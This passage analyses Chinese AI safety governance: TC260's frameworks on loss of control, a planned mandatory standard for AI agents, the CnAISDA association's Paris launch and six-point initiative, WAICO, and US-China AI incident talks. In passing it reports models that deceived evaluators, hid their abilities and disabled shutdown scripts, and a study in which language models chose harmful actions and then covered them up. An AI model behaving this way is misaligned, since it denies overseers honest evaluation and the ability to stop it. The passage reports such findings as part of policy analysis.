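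Chinese experts close to the process describe the change in 2.0 as large. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, called it a "major leap" in governance logic, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. According to Jiang, Hong Yanqing wrote that the new principle must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong also considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates in 2.0.

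Commentaries like these are partly publicity, and Wang's appeared on the CAC's website. Its publication there is also informative, because a regulator that thought talk of human survival absurd would be unlikely to publish it. Wang's employer, Shanghai AI Lab, has since gained influence, as its director now leads TC260's working group on AI safety.

Xi Jinping said at the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had raised the danger in January, but about future technologies in general. Other contributors noted that the speech called for new laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The principle on loss of control in 3.0, published two months later, lists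 the same four measures, so the drafters probably took them from the speech.

Arcesati nevertheless doubted that China's leaders are worried about alignment as AI safety researchers understand it. "Control" in Chinese AI policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the Communist Party's main theory journal had published an essay that seemed to favour a broad idea of human control, which included preserving human judgment and power. Sheehan and Singer write that AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's control.

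Arcesati's doubt is reasonable about the leaders but not about TC260. In entry 2.1.1(b) of 3.0, TC260 wrote that insufficient safety alignment during training can leave a model unable to internalise safety rules. That entry and the one on models deceiving evaluators and hiding abilities recognisably describe the problem that alignment researchers study.

The leadership may be moving the same way. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the theory journal *Qiushi* warned in November 2026 that an "intelligence explosion" might give AI aims that conflict with what people expect of it, and that humanity's existence might then be in danger. According to Matt Sheehan, no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. But the article may express only the journal's view, and it did not call for slowing down.

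There is little sign that anyone in China is slowing down. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". These companies are openly pursuing the process that TC260 asked people to be vigilant about. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, saw a real change of posture as Chinese models near the frontier, but noted that China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models. Sheehan and Singer, writing in 2025, also found that China gave development more weight than risk in both words and practice. Officials appear to believe that the risk is real and they can manage it without giving up speed.

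### Rules for emergencies and agents

Section 5.7 of TC260's framework 1.0 called for emergency plans and drills, and the first follow-up, an emergency-response guide, came out in 2025. The May 2026 guidelines applied similar ideas to agents. The Straits Times reports that they require developers to improve how they discover, block and recover from agents' improper behaviour, and that they name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. That wording could cover both a malfunction and an agent that ignores its instructions.

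In July 2026 the Standardization Administration of China approved a plan for a mandatory national standard on basic safety requirements for agent applications. 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a national research centre for industrial control security, describes it as the first mandatory national standard of its kind in the world. The CAC is in charge of the standard, and China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, leads the drafting.

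The plan came two months before Framework 3.0, so 3.0 cannot have prompted it. Framework 2.0 and the May guidelines are more likely to have influenced it. The standard is still stronger evidence of official concern than anything in the frameworks, because companies will have to comply with it.

The standard's effect on loss of control depends on its contents. The title uses *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, so the drafters could focus on stolen credentials and poisoned tools, which are easier to test and which companies already know how to handle. Requiring every agent to have a stop mechanism that it cannot tamper with would do more to address loss of control. The digest places the standard under services to the public, so even a strict version would probably not cover someone who runs a downloaded model in private.

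## How the association presents China's position abroad

CnAISDA, rather than TC260, has taken on the role of meeting foreign AI safety institutes. It has famous members and the government's support, but no visible power to commit China to anything. TC260 can turn its guidance into standards that Chinese companies follow.

### A network of existing institutions

The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute arose after the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced the first two such institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found no sign of a Chinese plan until June 2024, when several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference spoke favourably of the idea. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership made an AI safety supervision system a policy goal. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become China's institute, and websites appeared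 for institutes that claimed to be it already.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members. China was not among them, although some Chinese experts attended individually. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) gives three possible reasons: China had been too slow, the organisers had kept it out, or Chinese officials had feared the embarrassment of a refusal. Whichever is right, China needed some kind of institute to join the network.

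Eight institutions founded the association:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- **State-backed laboratories:** the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- **Government think tanks:** CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

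Unlike the other organizations, CCID works mostly on industrial policy and coordinates bodies such as the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it either provides administrative support or represents the "development" in the association's name.

Both think tanks belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and none of the eight members belongs to the CAC, which oversees TC260. The association therefore has no obvious authority to speak for the frameworks. However, Zhou Bowen, one of the association's leading figures, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety.

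Its other experts include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The association's best-known advocate is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, although its website does not list her.

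Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA, which has a Tsinghua address and phone number. Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events in Paris, called the association "a loose network without a secretariat or executive body". By contrast, Britain's AI safety institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, and it tests advanced models itself.

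Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations, so a network is not unusual in itself. Singer and colleagues think a network suited the Chinese government because the government did not have to choose among rival institutions. Geopolitechs suspects that the institutions had no common leadership and that the government was undecided. Both explanations fit the months of competing bids.

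The association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". It puts development first, whereas the official English name puts safety first. Singer and colleagues think this may be deliberate, meant to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. But the English usage is too inconsistent to prove much. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, which helped organise the launch, put development first in the English title of its summary, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

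### The launch in Paris

The association held its launch on 11 February 2025 as an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Tsinghua institute organised the event. More than 150 people registered on site, and the organisers counted over 140,000 viewers online.

Xue Lan chaired the event and introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, and said it would represent the Chinese side in dialogue with the other institutes. Yao said AI safety research was booming in China. Shen Weixing, a Tsinghua law professor, argued that security should create good conditions for innovation and not be an excuse to sacrifice development. Wei Liang of CAICT listed China's work on standards, including the draft standards system that TC260 had published a month earlier. Two other Chinese speakers, Tang Jie and Hu Guodong, talked mainly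 about the path to human-level AI and about uses of AI in farming, industry and medicine.

The clearest warnings about loss of control in the organisers' summary came from the foreign guests. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, said that managing this risk depends on coordination among the few countries with the most advanced technology, and that the UN's role is limited. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted powerful systems to pass strict safety evaluations before deployment, as new medicines must.

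The association also presented a six-point initiative, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese:

1. **A global framework.** The UN would be the central platform for consultation, and AI safety institutes would discuss common risks and share good practice. The world should know about the most advanced systems and be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models".
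2. **Misuse.** Countries would act together against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised crime.
3. **Substantial risks.** Scientists and governments would agree on the risks and on red lines, meaning limits that AI must not cross. They would set early-warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and governments would spend more on safety research.
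4. **Transparency.** Research institutions, companies and governments would share information about safety standards, regulation and technology.
5. **Technical safeguards.** Countries would set up research networks and expert panels to identify and assess risks, and would exchange tools.
6. **Capacity-building.** Leading AI countries would help developing ones with infrastructure, safety testing platforms and policy advice.

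Point 3 is the most striking, because France and India had launched their own institutes a few weeks earlier without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. The Chinese version is weaker because it calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds, which developers can be held to. A general call for warnings commits nobody. The difference may only be loose translation, but a foreign negotiator who wants to build on point 3 should ask which version the association stands by.

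All six points are proposals for the world. The association did not offer to test a Chinese model, publish a result or meet a deadline.

### Open source and loss of control

The initiative does not mention open-source models. The closest it comes is in point 1, where the Chinese text refers to the "distribution" (分发) of dangerous models. Publishing a model's weights is a way of distributing it, so a literal reader could conclude that governments should be able to stop the release of a dangerous open model. But the association did not define a dangerous model or propose who should decide.

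Chinese diplomacy did address open-source AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the organisers of the World AI Conference (WAIC) released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the July 2025 event, calling for an "open source compliance system" and safety guidelines for open-source communities. The organisers issued it in the conference's name, not CnAISDA's. CnAISDA may have preferred to say nothing about open-source AI because Chinese companies lead the field and its foreign counterparts worry about misuse.

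The association, which presents itself as China's AI safety institute, has said a little more about loss of control. It accepts that AI might threaten human existence and wants the technology to be "safe, controllable, and reliable", but it has not described how AI might escape control or what a developer should do about it. TC260's version 3.0 is a better source on how Chinese institutions view loss of control, because it is much more specific and gives examples of models that disabled shutdown scripts and hid their abilities from testers.

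### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio

Fu Ying spoke at a Tony Blair Institute forum in Paris on 10 February, the day before the launch. She shared the panel with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report. BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* describes her teasing him about the report's length. The Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages, and she had not finished it.

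Fu Ying, who leads the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, was asked why China had no AI safety institute. She answered that China had set up an equivalent with government support, and had chosen a network so that everyone could take part, according to the centre's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025).

Fu's case for cooperation went back to a 2019 meeting in Beijing with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. She told him that China and the United States could find a way to keep AI under control if they worked together. If they used advanced AI against each other, she said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". In Fu (2025), *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, an opinion article based on the panel, she blamed "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress" for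 poisoning the atmosphere. She called geopolitical interference a third level of concern about AI safety, after the risks of today's applications and those of future AI.

That third level makes American policy a safety problem, much as TC260 counts foreign chip controls as an *anquan* risk. The argument about rivalry is sound, because a government that fears losing a race has less reason to stop and test. But Fu blamed only one side and did not say what China would offer in return.

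Fu argued that open source gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", and that the secrecy of the big American companies makes people nervous. Bengio objected that criminals can misuse open models, but conceded that, from a safety point of view, problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's open model than in ChatGPT. The BBC and Fu's own centre both report his objection and his concession.

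The two mostly discussed different dangers. Openness helps researchers find flaws, but it does not stop a criminal from using the model as it is. TC260 acknowledged both dangers in version 3.0 of its framework.

Fu presented her view of open source as the view of Chinese academics and companies, and in the article she presented it as her own understanding. It is not the association's position or government policy. A foreign audience could easily have missed the distinction, because she had just announced the association.

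### Conferences, tests and contacts

Singer and colleagues named WAIC 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home, and the association did fairly well. It organised the plenary on development and safety, the first main session at the conference to focus explicitly on safety. Bengio took part, as did Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has warned that AI must stay under human control. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

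Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said there that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, this was the first time an official had publicly confirmed the government's support. Huo did not give the association any regulatory task, and government support alone does not imply a mandate.

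The most concrete result of the plenary was a new version of the voluntary safety commitments that CAICT and an industry alliance had launched in December 2024. Companies also promised to take part in international dialogue and to assess the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. The new text dropped the earlier mention of agents and did not define the "frontier" risks that companies should prevent. Concordia AI counted five new signatories on top of the original 17. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers, noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round.

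Individual members do almost all the testing. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks and an evaluation of 18 models for dangers such as self-replication, deception and help with biological weapons. The lab used evaluation software from Britain's institute, so British methods are in use in China even without a formal agreement. In an earlier study that Concordia AI summarises, researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute ran 14,400 simulated decisions with 12 language models in scenarios such as war and pandemics. Many models chose harmful actions without being told to and then tried to cover them up.

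This work would exist without the association. CnAISDA could add something by giving foreigners one place to find it, or by getting members to agree on a common test. There is some movement towards common tests. On 18 July 2026, during WAIC, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening on evaluation and standards for more than 70 people (Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"*, 2026). Yao presented new safety benchmarks and automated evaluations from Tsinghua, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Lab presented a scale for rating the maturity of an organisation's safety work.

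Yao named three main risks of the most advanced AI: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and the erosion of human thinking. The second presumably refers to agents that work for a long time without supervision. The list is more direct than anything in the 2025 initiative, but it was Yao's own, and Yao had warned of human extinction long before the association existed.

The guests were members of the British, American, Singaporean, South Korean, Indian and Dutch delegations to WAIC, and science officials from foreign embassies. They discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards, an idea Zhou Bowen has also raised at TC260. The organisers reported no agreement or joint test with any foreign institute. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but that project involved only one of the association's members. The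 United States put BAAI on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in March 2025. The listing does not forbid American researchers from talking to BAAI, but it gives them a reason to avoid contact.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The Carnegie paper and Geopolitechs both describe CnAISDA as mainly a platform for talking to foreigners, but they differ on how long it will matter. The Carnegie paper describes a group of respected experts with some state backing, held back by a lack of resources, tension with the United States and a government that cares more about growth. In September 2025, Geopolitechs predicted that a new world AI organisation would replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

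Premier Li Qiang had proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at WAIC two months earlier. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, but WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance in August, as SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports.

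WAICO already has much more diplomatic weight than CnAISDA. It is an independent intergovernmental organisation outside the UN system, and its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, according to Caixin Global (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day, Xi Jinping promised Global South countries 5,000 AI training places over five years.

Even so, the prediction has not come true so far. Two days after the signing, CnAISDA held its closed-door evening in the same city, and the organisers still described the association as representing China in exchanges with AI safety institutes. WAICO and CnAISDA also have different partners. The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play* reports that no Western country signed the WAICO agreement. China therefore cannot use WAICO to compare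 test methods with the British or American institute. WAICO's goals, as first announced, were innovation, closing the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinated governance, and did not include testing dangerous models.

Geopolitechs may still be right about where attention will go. Chinese leaders have publicly backed WAICO and have left CnAISDA to professors and think tanks. If WAICO sets up its own safety body, that body could take over the association's work on helping developing countries, the sixth point of its initiative, and perhaps more.

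### The talks with the United States

The cooperation Fu Ying hoped for between China and the United States looked unlikely in 2025. In May 2026, during Donald Trump's visit to China, the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to the foreign ministry's spokesperson in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The governments had not formally discussed AI risks for two years. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". That goal resembles the association's call to curb dangerous models and would be hard to reach without discussing open weights.

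Bessent proposed a system of AI incident alerts to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, with chip export controls not open to negotiation, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to the United States later that week, both sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold the next round of talks in November, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

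Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). CnAISDA presents itself as China's counterpart on these subjects, but neither government has announced a role for it. The US Treasury and Chinese trade negotiators have handled the talks, and a week after Bessent's speech it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

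People close to the association may have helped bring about the governments' agreement on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. On 12 May, just before Trump arrived, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Fu's centre, proposed a list of narrow steps that included such a channel and technical exchanges on safety evaluation. The governments agreed on a channel four months later. This does not prove that Fu or Xiao influenced the decision, since Bessent made the formal proposal and an emergency line is an obvious idea for two rival powers.

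Other Chinese experts would resist a deal aimed at open models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, which is not a member of the association, supported sharing incident reports and evaluation methods but warned against using AI security to justify restricting open-source models. Concordia AI stresses that such views are not government policy. If Bessent presses the point about non-state actors, Chinese negotiators will have to take a position on open weights, something the association has so far avoided doing.
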